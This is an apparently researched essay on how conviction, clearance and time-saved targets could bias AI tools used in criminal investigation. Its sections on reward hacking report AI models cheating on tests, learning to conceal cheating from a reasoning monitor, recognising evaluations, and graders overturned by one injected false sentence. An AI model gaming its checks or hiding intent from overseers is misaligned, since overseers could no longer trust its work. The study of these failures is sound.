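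Suppose an office tracks 18 indicators, two for each of the nine objectives, and each has an even chance of improving by luck in a given year. If they move independently, nine will improve on average and the chance that none will is about one in 262,000, so a district attorney seeking re-election will almost always have an improvement to cite.

Offices might lose less by dropping the conviction rate than this suggests. The Association of Prosecuting Attorneys, a professional body that helps offices adopt the new indicators, says conviction rates are not an accurate measure of prosecutors' performance. Because offices count cases differently, the rate is more useful for tracking one office over time than for comparing offices. An office can keep publishing it for that purpose without rewarding anyone for raising it.

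The best answer to the objection is to publish several measures together, with definitions that the office can't change. The Office of Justice Programs' *Justice Counts Technical Implementation Guide for Prosecution* (2023) lists such measures, including the number of cases referred, declined, diverted, prosecuted and concluded, and the number of violations that led to discipline. If an office raises its conviction rate by refusing difficult cases, the number declined should rise too. Voters don't need to follow every figure, because journalists, defence lawyers and rival candidates can look for the ones that got worse.

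Publishing the measures together works less well against one-sided investigation, because an unchecked alibi may not make any of these figures look worse. Finding one requires someone outside the office to read the file, as the inspectors did with rape cases in England and Wales, which takes far more work than counting verdicts.

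## How the same targets could distort an AI investigator

Reading case files closely takes a lot of staff time, and police and prosecutors have begun to use AI for some of it. The evidence on these tools is recent and thin, mostly news reports and claims by agencies and vendors. There is also a test of how readily language models assume guilt, as well as two older scandals over automated accusations against benefit claimants.

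### What agencies use in 2026

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, use a program called Closure to search jail calls, interviews, photographs and old case files. KTOO's *Anchorage police adopt AI to analyze investigative data* reports that they tested it for four months, mainly on jail calls, before the city's assembly approved a five-year, $375,000 contract. Detectives there sometimes listen to more than 1,000 hours of calls to find one name or threat. City lawyers and prosecutors reviewed the software and concluded that it would not harm prosecutions, but that leaves open whether it would help anyone find exculpatory evidence.

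Prosecutors in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, use a tool that a local company, Foltrigg.ai, designed for them free of charge. It searches and summarises digital evidence, and the Shelby County District Attorney's Office says the tool makes no decisions. Salt Lake County's prosecutors use AI to search video and transcripts. Their district attorney, Sim Gill, told KSL (2026) that when five officers attend a 45-minute call, their body cameras produce nearly four hours of footage. Software can find the relevant minutes for a lawyer, but Gill says his office won't delegate charging decisions to it.

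People still make the decisions in all three places, but the tools influence which evidence they look at. A prosecutor who reads only the passages a tool has flagged may miss an alibi mentioned elsewhere.

The evidence an AI tool finds also depends on what the user asks for. Mike Holley, a district attorney in Texas, told KSL that his office had asked an AI tool to find every place where a man was talking to somebody who identified as a child. That was reasonable at the sentencing stage, after a conviction for sexual abuse. Prosecutors also checked the flagged messages against the original records. During an investigation, a request like this would return only incriminating evidence unless someone also asked for messages that suggested innocence.

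Some tools can do both. Shelby County's district attorney, Steve Mulroy, says Foltrigg.ai points out evidence that might help or hurt the prosecution's case. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026) reports that Closure can suggest other suspects and theories. Anchorage's police chief told Axios that this helps detectives "tighten up loose ends" before trial. That could mean properly ruling out another suspect, or just preparing a reply to the defence.

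A user who wants a particular result can also ask for it outright. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* describes allegations that a detective in Derbyshire, England, told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, but the detective has not been charged. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), is investigating allegations that a Derbyshire detective used Microsoft Copilot to justify decisions, though this may be a different officer. If the allegations in Thorne's account are true, the bias came from the detective's instructions, not from a target built into the software.

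Agencies and vendors judge these tools mainly by time saved and cases closed. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* describes an Oklahoma City detective who used to spend about 20 hours a week on murder suspects' jail calls and now spends less than five, using a tool called Longeye. Its maker claims to have compressed about 34 years of detective work into a few months. Government Technology reports that the company was negotiating contracts to help police departments close cases. Police1's *Unleashing the “superhuman” investigator*, a sponsored page for another vendor, Veritone, promises higher clearance rates. In Police1's *Five witnesses, five suspect descriptions*, the transcription company Rev advertises a webinar on finding contradictions "before the defense does". These pages show what vendors think police want to buy, but they are not evidence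 that the tools deliver it. Courts have not yet decided most of the cases in which police used Longeye.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, including finding passages where witness statements corroborate each other and identifying what a statement still lacks to prove an offence. None of the tasks is to look for contradictions or other suspects. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, but it suggests that police would find it easy to use these tools mainly to build cases.

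There is still a strong argument for using AI investigators. Axios cites a survey in which nearly 70 per cent of investigators said they lacked time to review all the digital data in their cases. A recording that could clear an innocent suspect doesn't help if nobody plays it. But AI reduces only the effort of searching, and an investigator with a target to meet can still lose a clearance by finding evidence that the suspect is innocent.

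None of these agencies or vendors says it trained its tool on convictions, and there doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case of an AI investigator in use that was trained on them. The closest may be a system that prosecutors in Pudong, Shanghai, built and tested. The South China Morning Post reported in December 2021 that the system's developers had trained it on more than 17,000 past cases and claimed over 97 per cent accuracy in bringing charges for eight common crimes. Because Chinese courts so rarely acquit anyone, such data would contain very few examples of innocence.

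A conviction or clearance target could still affect an AI investigator through its training data, the reward its developers use in training, or an agency's choice of which product to keep.

### Learning from guilty verdicts

If 980 of 1,000 past cases ended in conviction, a system that labels every case guilty is 98 per cent accurate. Its false guilty rate, the share of not-guilty cases that it labels guilty, is 100 per cent. A more useful system might recognise 15 of the 20 acquittals but wrongly clear 30 of the 980 guilty defendants. Its false guilty rate would be 25 per cent, but its accuracy would be only 96.5 per cent, so developers who chose between the two on accuracy would pick the system that never clears anybody.

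Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested how strongly language models lean towards predicting guilt. Both work at Seoul National University, and Jeong also works for the Korean National Police Agency. They collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, with 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions. The models predicted each verdict from a description of the facts. Such descriptions usually follow the prosecution's account, even when the court acquits.

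Earlier researchers had tried to correct this bias by training a model on invented innocent cases. The model wrongly classified the defendant as guilty in about 9 per cent of invented innocent cases like those in its training, but in 83 per cent of the real Korean acquittals. It had probably learned to recognise unnatural signs of innocence in the invented stories.

Jeong and Lee's method needs no further training. The model decides, in order, whether the conduct meets the definition of the crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. After each decision, a second copy of the model, instructed to act as a defence lawyer, makes the best objection it can from the facts. The first copy then decides again, and the process stops with an acquittal if any answer favours the defendant.

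In one of the Korean cases, a man who had lost money at cards returned with a knife and stabbed the defendant. Someone took the knife away, and the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police arrived. The man later died. The model first answered that the force was not justified. But the defendant had called the police twice while he waited, and a defence lawyer could use those calls to argue that he meant only to restrain his attacker.

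The table compares the same three-question method with and without the defence lawyer, on the real Korean cases.

| Model | False guilty rate without the lawyer | With the lawyer | Guilty cases wrongly cleared without the lawyer | With the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.5% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.2% | 29.9% | 1.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 46.4% | 45.1% | 19.1% |

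The method greatly improved Qwen's results but made Llama more likely to label acquitted defendants guilty. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini's false guilty rate fell only from 59.7 to 58.5 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 76.8 to 62 per cent. All these models date from 2024 or 2025 and most are small, so newer systems may behave differently.

The lawyer seems to work mainly by making the model more willing to acquit, and less by helping it tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Jeong and Lee call it a counterweight. When they added the lawyer to the model trained on invented cases, the model acquitted 99.6 per cent of the guilty defendants in a different dataset.

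Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how common innocence is. In the Korean data, where 62 per cent of cases are acquittals, Qwen with the lawyer wrongly labels about 1,440 fewer acquitted defendants guilty but clears about 275 more guilty ones. In the example of 1,000 cases with 20 acquittals, the same error rates would mean about 14 fewer innocent defendants labelled guilty and about 209 more guilty ones cleared. That is roughly 15 guilty people cleared for each innocent one protected, more than the ten in the old maxim that Jeong and Lee quote in support of their method. Accuracy would fall from 88 to 69 per cent, so a buyer judging only by accuracy would reject the lawyer.

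Telling the Qwen model in general terms to criticise its own reasoning didn't help, and left its false guilty rate at 86 per cent. Having several copies of the model debate the case cut that rate to 43 per cent and wrongly cleared only 5 per cent of guilty defendants, which many courts might prefer. A specific instruction to argue against guilt did work, much as O'Brien found that people became less biased when they considered why they might be wrong about a suspect.

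The models in this study read a finished account of the facts and did not look for new ones. In many of the acquittals, police had the right person and the outcome depended on a legal question, such as whether an unpaid debt amounted to fraud. The study is therefore good evidence that models can adopt the prosecution's view from a document, but it doesn't measure how often an AI investigator would miss an alibi.

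### Cases without a verdict

Courts give verdicts only in cases that prosecutors charge, so a system trained on verdicts learns nothing from the cases of suspects who were never charged. This omission can badly mislead it about alibis.

Suppose 100 suspects each offer an alibi. Detectives confirm 40 of the alibis and release those suspects. Prosecutors charge the other 60, and courts convict 57. In the court records, 95 per cent of defendants who offered an alibi were found guilty, although at least 40 of the original 100 suspects were telling the truth. A system trained on those records could treat alibis as hardly worth checking, because the detectives' checks had kept the 40 confirmed alibis out of the records.

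Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as one example. Researchers can see whether released defendants reoffended, but not whether jailed defendants would have if released. Differences between strict and lenient judges can help fill the gap. Similarly, if one prosecutor charges the kind of case that another drops, the verdicts give some idea of what might have happened in the dropped cases. This wouldn't help with suspects whom every prosecutor would release.

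Verdicts can also be unreliable. An innocent person's guilty plea enters the data as a correct "guilty" answer and stays there unless someone corrects it after an exoneration. Clearance data are worse in one respect, because they include exceptional clearances, which no court has tested.

Verdicts also reflect the prejudices of juries, so a system that predicts verdicts accurately has learned the "bookmaker's approach", which English law forbids prosecutors to use when deciding whether to charge.

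### Rewards and reward hacking

Developers often refine an AI system through reinforcement learning. The system produces many answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

Nobody has published an example of these targets distorting an AI's work in a criminal investigation. The table gives some predictions based on how the same measures can go wrong in human offices.

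| What earns the reward | An unwanted way to earn it |
|---|---|
| Leads that end in a charge | Name people with criminal records, whom police may charge more readily |
| Agreement with past verdicts | Nearly always answer "guilty" |
| Good ratings from detectives | Support whichever suspect the detective already has |
| Hours saved | Write short summaries that leave out contradictions |

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that AI assistants tended to give answers that matched their users' views, and that people sometimes preferred such answers to correct ones. A detective under pressure to clear cases may sincerely rate an answer as more useful when it confirms their suspicion. If the developer then trains the system on those ratings, the detective's clearance target affects the system even though nobody has written it into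 the objective.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, contains the best-known measurements of this effect. They used one large scoring model as a stand-in for the true goal and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the language model's score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

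For two ways of optimising, these curves described the true score R well:

Choosing the best of several answers: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α describes how quickly the true score improves at the start, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts this improvement. Researchers estimate both numbers from the data, and the values differ between the two methods.

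With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score from choosing the best answer peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It falls to 1.6 at d = 8, and by d = 10 the whole gain is gone. A more accurate imitation lowers β, so the decline starts at a higher d. Larger scoring models, trained on more examples, generally did better in the experiments.

These curves quantify a version of Goodhart's law. An AI investigator rewarded for charges might improve at first, because finding the offender is one way to obtain a charge. With more training, it might start to rely on whatever persuades a prosecutor. But the formulas describe language models answering ordinary requests, and nobody knows the values of α and β for police work.

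More recent models also exploit their tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A more generous scoring rule could therefore make the same model's time horizon look more than 20 times as long, though METR did not regard either figure as robust.

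METR could examine what the model had done. A police department that saw only a rising clearance rate would be less able to tell good detection from a trick. Developers can penalise the tricks they know about, but it is hard to penalise an AI investigator for leaving an alibi unchecked, because its output may contain nothing false.

### Which tool an agency keeps

An agency could introduce a target without training an AI itself, by buying several tools and keeping the one with the best figures. The table shows two imaginary products that a police department tries on the same 100 cases.

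| | Cases cleared | Right person | Wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that stops at the first plausible suspect | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Tool that also looks for contradictions | 52 | 51 | 1 |

The two tools solve the same number of cases correctly, and in all eight of the extra cases the first tool clears, it identifies the wrong person. A department that compares clearance rates will renew the contract for the first tool. The maker of the second tool may then remove its search for contradictions, even though no one decided to make investigations less neutral.

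This resembles the best-of-several method in Gao and colleagues' experiments, on a much smaller scale. A department that tries two or three products applies little optimisation pressure, but many departments choosing over several years, while vendors copy whatever sells, would apply more.

The clearest evidence on purchasing so far concerns whether the tools save time. Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024) describes a three-month trial of Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into draft police reports. The Anchorage department decided against buying it because it hadn't saved officers significant time. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, say studies have found that such tools don't save time and can introduce errors even when officers review the drafts.

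Time saved is a poor test of a tool like this, because careful checking takes time. If a tool saves ten hours on a case and an officer spends six checking its findings against the recordings, the department saves only four hours, whereas it would save all ten if the officer checked nothing. Thorne makes a similar point about the burden of verification and argues that it may be justified in criminal justice.

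Calder and colleagues show why the checking matters. If a language model added something to a witness statement that made a weak case look stronger, prosecutors might charge a suspect they would otherwise have released. The addition could also damage a strong case if the defence noticed it and used it to discredit the witness. Either way, an agency that measures hours would record a time saving until the error came to light.

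Accuracy can matter more than speed. The prosecutors' office in King County, Washington, refuses AI-written police reports because it fears damaging errors, according to The Indiana Lawyer. Prosecutors have to defend a report in court, so they have a reason to care about its accuracy that the department buying the software may not share. But this protects suspects only against errors that are likely to be discovered, and no one may ever notice that a witness was missed.

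### Automated accusations in Michigan and Australia

Governments have already used software to accuse large numbers of people, though in welfare cases and with simpler programs than today's AI. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' records and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without human involvement. When the two didn't match, MiDAS sent a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The agency demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

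The agency later reviewed the fraud findings made before it stopped the fully automatic process in 2015. Its first results covered 22,427 automatic findings, of which 93 per cent were wrong. By 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 automatic findings and found about 34,000 of them, or 85 per cent, wrong. Of another 22,589 findings with some human involvement, 44 per cent were wrong.

These percentages give the share of accusations that were wrong. They are not false guilty rates, which would also require the number of honest claimants the system did not accuse. The difference between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But staff still took part in almost 10,000 wrong findings, which shows that having a human in the process is weak protection.

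The review counted errors and didn't establish that anyone had set a revenue target. But the penalties went into a state fund, which grew from a few million dollars to tens of millions. That gave the state a financial reason to be slow to question the results, much as conviction fees once gave American prosecutors one.

The link with a financial goal is better documented in Australia. Between 2015 and 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, the government compared benefit claimants' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. It often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

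Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for six months with no income, and reports all of it correctly. Robodebt divided the A$26,000 across the year's 26 fortnights, so the claimant seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Before the scheme, officials often asked employers for pay records when figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, they left claimants to find the records themselves, sometimes years later. This saved staff time because officials no longer looked for the evidence most likely to clear people.

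The government admitted early on that about one in five people it contacted owed nothing. The problem was larger than that, because averaging was not a lawful basis for the other debts either. The Federal Court, when it approved a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission traced the scheme to a search for budget savings. Officials had presented it as a way to save large sums and continued it despite legal doubts and complaints. By the commission's figures, the scheme cost the government over A$500 million more than it saved.

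In both cases, people wrote crude rules that produced large amounts of money on paper, and officials were slow to ask whether the claims were true. The software did not learn to cheat, so an AI investigator bought to raise clearance rates could go wrong in the same way even if its training were perfectly neutral. Criminal cases have protections that these schemes lacked, since a prosecutor must normally approve a serious charge and a defendant can demand a trial. But most defendants plead guilty, so a court may never test the software's work.

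### How AI differs from a human prosecutor

An AI investigator doesn't run for election, seek promotion or hope for a job at a private law firm, and it doesn't fear embarrassment if it changes its answer after naming a suspect. If its developers reward it equally for finding evidence for or against a suspect, it could follow the duty of neutrality more consistently than an overworked detective. But conviction and clearance targets can still affect the careers of the people around it. Detectives choose what to ask it, police chiefs decide which contracts to renew, and vendors depend on those contracts, so any of them can pass on the pressure to meet those targets.

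An AI tool's errors can also affect more cases than one detective's. A detective who distrusts alibis harms the suspects in their own cases, but colleagues may not share the fault. A tool with the same fault repeats it at every agency that uses it, and Longeye alone had 35 agencies as customers in 2026.

A shared tool also weakens the second check that the defence is supposed to provide. If the prosecution and the defence search the recordings independently and each misses one exculpatory call in ten, both will miss only about one in 100. If they run the same search on the same software, they may both miss the same one in ten. Longeye offers discounts to public defenders, who badly need the help, but they would gain more from the software if they also searched in ways the prosecution had not.

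On the other hand, a fault that affects every case is easier to find and correct. Michigan could review tens of thousands of fraud findings because the system had recorded them. A software update can also reach every user, whereas detectives have to change their habits individually.

Software can keep a record of its searches, which may be its most useful difference from a human detective. When a detective doesn't check an alibi, the file usually doesn't show it. A search log could show that someone searched for the suspect's name 40 times and never searched for the employer who could have confirmed where he was. Longeye keeps an audit trail and links each finding to its source. A language model's explanation of its answer is no substitute for such a log because, as Thorne notes, it may not match how the model reached that answer.

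A log helps a suspect only if someone outside the investigation can read it. The Oklahoma City detective told reporters that her department would treat Longeye's output as internal work product, which it would probably not have to disclose. California and Utah require police to say when they have used AI to write a report, but a public defenders' leader who supported California's law doubts that such laws cover search tools. Without the log, a defence lawyer has to guess which searches nobody made, just as with a human detective.

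## Objectives and tests for an AI investigator

Researchers have proposed or tested several alternatives to scoring an AI investigator on convictions, clearances or hours saved. No published trial seems to have tested them in a police or prosecutors' office, so the evidence comes from experiments with language models, mostly on other tasks, and from legal scholars' experience with forensic software.

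### Case files with known answers

Examiners can test an AI investigator on a case file whose answer they already know. They might hide ten incriminating and ten exculpatory items among thousands of messages, recordings and reports, and count how many of each the system finds. A system that finds nine incriminating and four exculpatory items has the same overall score, 65 per cent, as one that finds seven and six. If examiners instead score each system by the lower of its two rates, the first gets 40 per cent and the second 60 per cent, and a developer who wants a higher score has to work on whichever kind of evidence the system finds less often.

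One file is too few for a fair comparison of the two sides. A system with the same 65 per cent chance of finding each item on either side would average only about 57 per cent if each file were scored on its weaker side, because chance usually leaves one side with a lower score. Examiners should add up the results from many files before comparing the sides.

The correct answer also needs to vary across the test files. Suppose that in 40 of 100 files the police suspect is guilty, in another 40 the suspect is innocent and the evidence points to someone else, and in the last 20 the evidence is too weak to identify anyone. A system that always agrees with the police is right 40 times and wrong about every innocent suspect, while one that never names anyone is right 20 times. Without the last 20 files, a system would get no credit for reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

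Suitable files are hard to find. Cases that ended in DNA exoneration are real and have a fairly certain answer, but a well-known case may be in a language model's training data, so the model could reproduce the answer without investigating. Police trainers could instead stage a crime and write the evidence for it. Invented evidence has a weakness too, since Jeong and Lee found that a model trained on invented innocent cases still labelled most real acquitted defendants guilty.

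A system could find every planted item by flagging every document, so its score should also fall with each irrelevant document it flags. It could also perform better in tests than in real work if it recognized the tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Examiners can reduce this problem by planting evidence in copies of real files, keeping the copies secret from vendors and replacing them regularly.

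The closest published experiment is *Hiding in Plain Sight*, from a Columbia University law journal. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences and wrote a second version of each with a planted flaw. Eight flaws were minor, four were moderate, and eight were severe, such as a misidentified suspect. The experiment used ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, a general model now several generations old, rather than the drafting software that companies already sell to prosecutors. The model wrote more than 140,000 memos for an imaginary prosecutor or defence lawyer, and in each it scored how strongly the case favoured charges.

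The model scored cases out of 100, with anything above 50 favouring charges. When a defence lawyer gave it detailed instructions, minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by only four to six points, while a severe flaw lowered it by about 35, enough to favour diversion or dismissal. When a prosecutor gave it short instructions, the average score was close to the charging threshold even with a severe flaw. In one report, police stopped someone merely for handing out flyers and then found crack cocaine. The model overlooked the probably unlawful search and recommended prosecution because the offence was serious. It still recommended prosecution in 36 per cent of the memos that mentioned a legal problem.

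The bias is probably smaller than the article suggests. The defence lawyer's instructions asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score may have been a sound forecast. The short and detailed instructions used different scoring scales, and the experiment didn't compare the memos with the recommendations of human prosecutors. Newer models may also do better. The method is still useful for testing AI investigators, because comparing the results for each report and its altered version shows whether a fact that should change the answer does so. Examiners could plant a confirmed alibi instead of a legal flaw. The 36 per cent figure is a reason to score a system's conclusion as well as its search, since a system can find the right fact and give it no weight.

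Pulvino and colleagues want both developers and independent researchers to test such tools extensively. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), a book chapter on criminal procedure, argues that testing in advance matters more for software than for human witnesses because a lawyer can't usefully cross-examine a program. A program also usually works the same way in every case, so testers can measure its accuracy beforehand. An expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine, found 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The court still allowed the reading as evidence but ordered changes to the program. The chapter recommends independent testing, in private if necessary to protect trade secrets.

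Vendors' own figures are a poor substitute for outside testing. *Scout* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to suggest which seized files an investigator should read first. Its developers withheld its accuracy on complete datasets because the models' output varies between runs and can skip findings. These problems are a reason to run each test many times, as Pulvino and colleagues did with 30 runs of every report, and publish the results. Courts don't always insist on outside testing. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of litigation, lists reliance on developers' own validation studies among the obstacles to independent evaluation.

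### Rewarding honest probabilities

An AI investigator could report how likely it is that a suspect committed the crime, and its reward could depend on how close that probability was to the truth. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does this with a simple penalty:

Penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the reported probability of guilt, and y is 1 if the suspect did it and 0 if not. If the system's best estimate is q, the penalty it can expect is:

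q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term stays the same whatever the system reports, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. If the system's best estimate is 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.30 for overstating its certainty at 1.0, and 0.25 for understating it at 0.5.

Unlike a charging target, the score also rewards searching for evidence, whether that evidence incriminates or clears the suspect. Suppose a further search has an even chance of settling the question and otherwise reveals nothing. The expected penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.105, because half the time the system can then report 1 or 0.

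Some evidence suggests that this works in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues added a Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers when they trained language models to reason. The models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better than after ordinary training, and their answers were no less accurate. However, the researchers could check the answers to their questions, which is not possible in most criminal investigations.

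Courts supply verdicts in large numbers, but a system scored with the verdict as y would forecast convictions rather than guilt. Suppose courts convict 95 per cent of guilty defendants in a certain kind of case and 60 per cent of innocent ones. If the chance of guilt is 0.7, the chance of conviction is (0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.845. The system minimises its expected penalty by reporting 0.845 instead of the actual chance of guilt, 0.7.

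Another problem is that an investigator, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose a message supports the suspect's alibi and would reduce the chance of conviction from 95 to 50 per cent. If the system passes the message on and reports 0.5, its expected penalty is 0.25. If it leaves the message out of the file and reports 0.95, its expected penalty is about 0.05. The Brier score therefore rewards hiding exculpatory evidence when y is the verdict, whereas hiding the message doesn't change y when y is the true answer about who committed the crime.

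Developers therefore need test files with known answers for this reward as well, and they need many of them, because nobody can tell from one case whether 0.7 was the right figure. About seven in ten of all the suspects to whom a system gives 0.7 should be guilty. If 98 per cent of the suspects in a test are guilty, a system can report 0.98 for everyone without investigating anything and have an expected penalty of only 0.02. Including plenty of innocent suspects prevents this, but developers would then have to adjust the system's probabilities to the mix of cases that police actually see.

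A model can also score well on average and be wrong about one person. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, used data on 5,278 Florida defendants to build models that predict rearrest. They could alter a model to reverse its prediction for any defendant they chose from the validation data while keeping its Brier score within 1 per cent of the original. These were statistical models, not investigators, but the same arithmetic applies to any average over thousands of people, so an agency could alter an AI investigator to get a particular suspect charged and still report a good Brier score.

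### Rewarding the method

Process measures could give an AI investigator credit for considering other suspects, checking an alibi and recording why it stopped searching. The data come from the system's search log. Examiners don't need to know who committed the crime, so they can apply these measures to live cases. However, judging people by their method had mixed results in experiments.

AI developers have tried a similar approach in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one scoring model on people's judgements of each step in a solution and another on whether the final answer was right. Each model then selected the attempt it scored highest out of 1,860 at each problem. The model trained on steps selected a correct solution for 78 per cent of problems, and the other for 72 per cent.

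An investigation is much harder to mark than algebra. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-by-step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts in the 2025 paper on its R1 model. Its researchers found it hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and they warned that using a model to score the steps leads to reward hacking. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success that year with a method called MONA, which rewards each step according to an overseer's opinion of where it will lead and ignores the final result. In three artificial settings, MONA prevented multi-step tricks that the system had learned under ordinary training. Its effectiveness is limited by how well the overseer can recognise a good step.

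Written reasons are the easiest part of the process to fake. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read the reasoning of a system that was cheating on coding tests, and it caught much of the cheating. When the researchers also penalised the system for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. An AI investigator rewarded for convincing reasons to stop could likewise learn to write better reasons and stop just as early. It would be safer to reward actions that can be confirmed from the log, such as a request for the employer's time records, and leave the written reasons for auditors to read.

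Even confirmed actions can be pointless. A system could list ten implausible suspects and dismiss them all, which O'Brien's experiments suggest would do little to reduce bias even in an honest person. Examiners should give more credit to checks that could have proved the main theory wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies language models' weakness at choosing such checks, which is separate from how they interpret the evidence they find. The classic test for people is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other sets of three to discover it. Most people propose sets that fit their first guess, so they never find out that it is wrong. In a burglary case, asking the employer whether the suspect was at work could disprove the theory, so it deserves more credit than a fifth search for messages about money.

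An agency with thousands of logs would probably use another AI system to grade them, and that grader can be biased too. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four language models to judge whether an AI agent had completed tasks such as moving records into a new database. The graders could run code and inspect the results. The researchers then added one false sentence claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. In the worst case, this overturned 40 per cent of the verdicts a grader had previously got right.

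The graders often found the decisive evidence and then ignored it. In the two Claude models tested, between 67 and 75 per cent of the harmful reversals came after the grader had investigated and stated the correct conclusion. Both models also changed their verdicts somewhat more often after longer investigations. That correlation was weak and may arise because harder tasks take longer, but it suggests that the length of an investigation is a poor process measure.

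The wording of the false sentence mattered more than its presence. Telling the grader that a fault existed changed its verdicts far more than asking it to check for the fault, and confident language had more effect than hedged language. Even a reviewer's remark that they had only skimmed the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but did not eliminate them, and they also stopped some hints from correcting mistakes.

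Police files are full of such sentences, since detectives record whom they suspect and why. A grader should therefore see the search log and the underlying evidence before anyone's opinion of the suspect, and agencies should phrase the grader's instructions as questions. Training an AI investigator against the grader makes the problem harder. Brown and colleagues cite 2026 research in which purpose-built AI graders became less robust as developers trained other systems against them. People with no stake in the case should regularly regrade a random sample of the logs, so that agencies don't rely on the AI grader's scores alone to judge improvement.

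### A separate search for the defence

Following Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for two partisan investigators, one AI system could search for incriminating evidence and another for exculpatory evidence. Each would earn credit for relevant items that someone had confirmed against the original recording or document. Both would need access to the same files at the same time.

Experiments with language models give this idea some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But both models had the whole story, and one of the two answers was always correct. In a criminal case, the most important recording may be missing from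 the file, and both sides' theories may be wrong.

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) has a similarly encouraging theoretical result, with a similar condition. It models a jury that treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, even though two opponents selected it. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, provided that both opponents produce evidence.

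Real defendants often can't meet that condition. For *Neglected Discovery*, Turner et al. (2024) interviewed Texas defence lawyers, who knew that many of their colleagues failed to review the evidence even in felony cases. They blamed the volume of digital material, a lack of technical skill, heavy caseloads and low pay, among other things. AI could help with the volume. *Parity in Practice*, a white paper from NACDL, the main US association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that its members should use AI ethically to keep pace. Brown (2026), reporting on the white paper in *Criminal defense lawyers have duty to use AI, paper argues*, writes that defender organisations in several states have already used AI to review body-camera footage and find inconsistencies. Prosecutors use it too, which has raised concern about a gap in resources.

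If the police fund and control both systems, they can give the exculpatory search a smaller budget, a weaker model or fewer files. They could also infer the defence's plans from the search log. A defence lawyer who searches for a cousin's name 30 times is probably thinking of blaming the cousin. Public money should therefore pay for the defence's system, but the defence should control its instructions and log.

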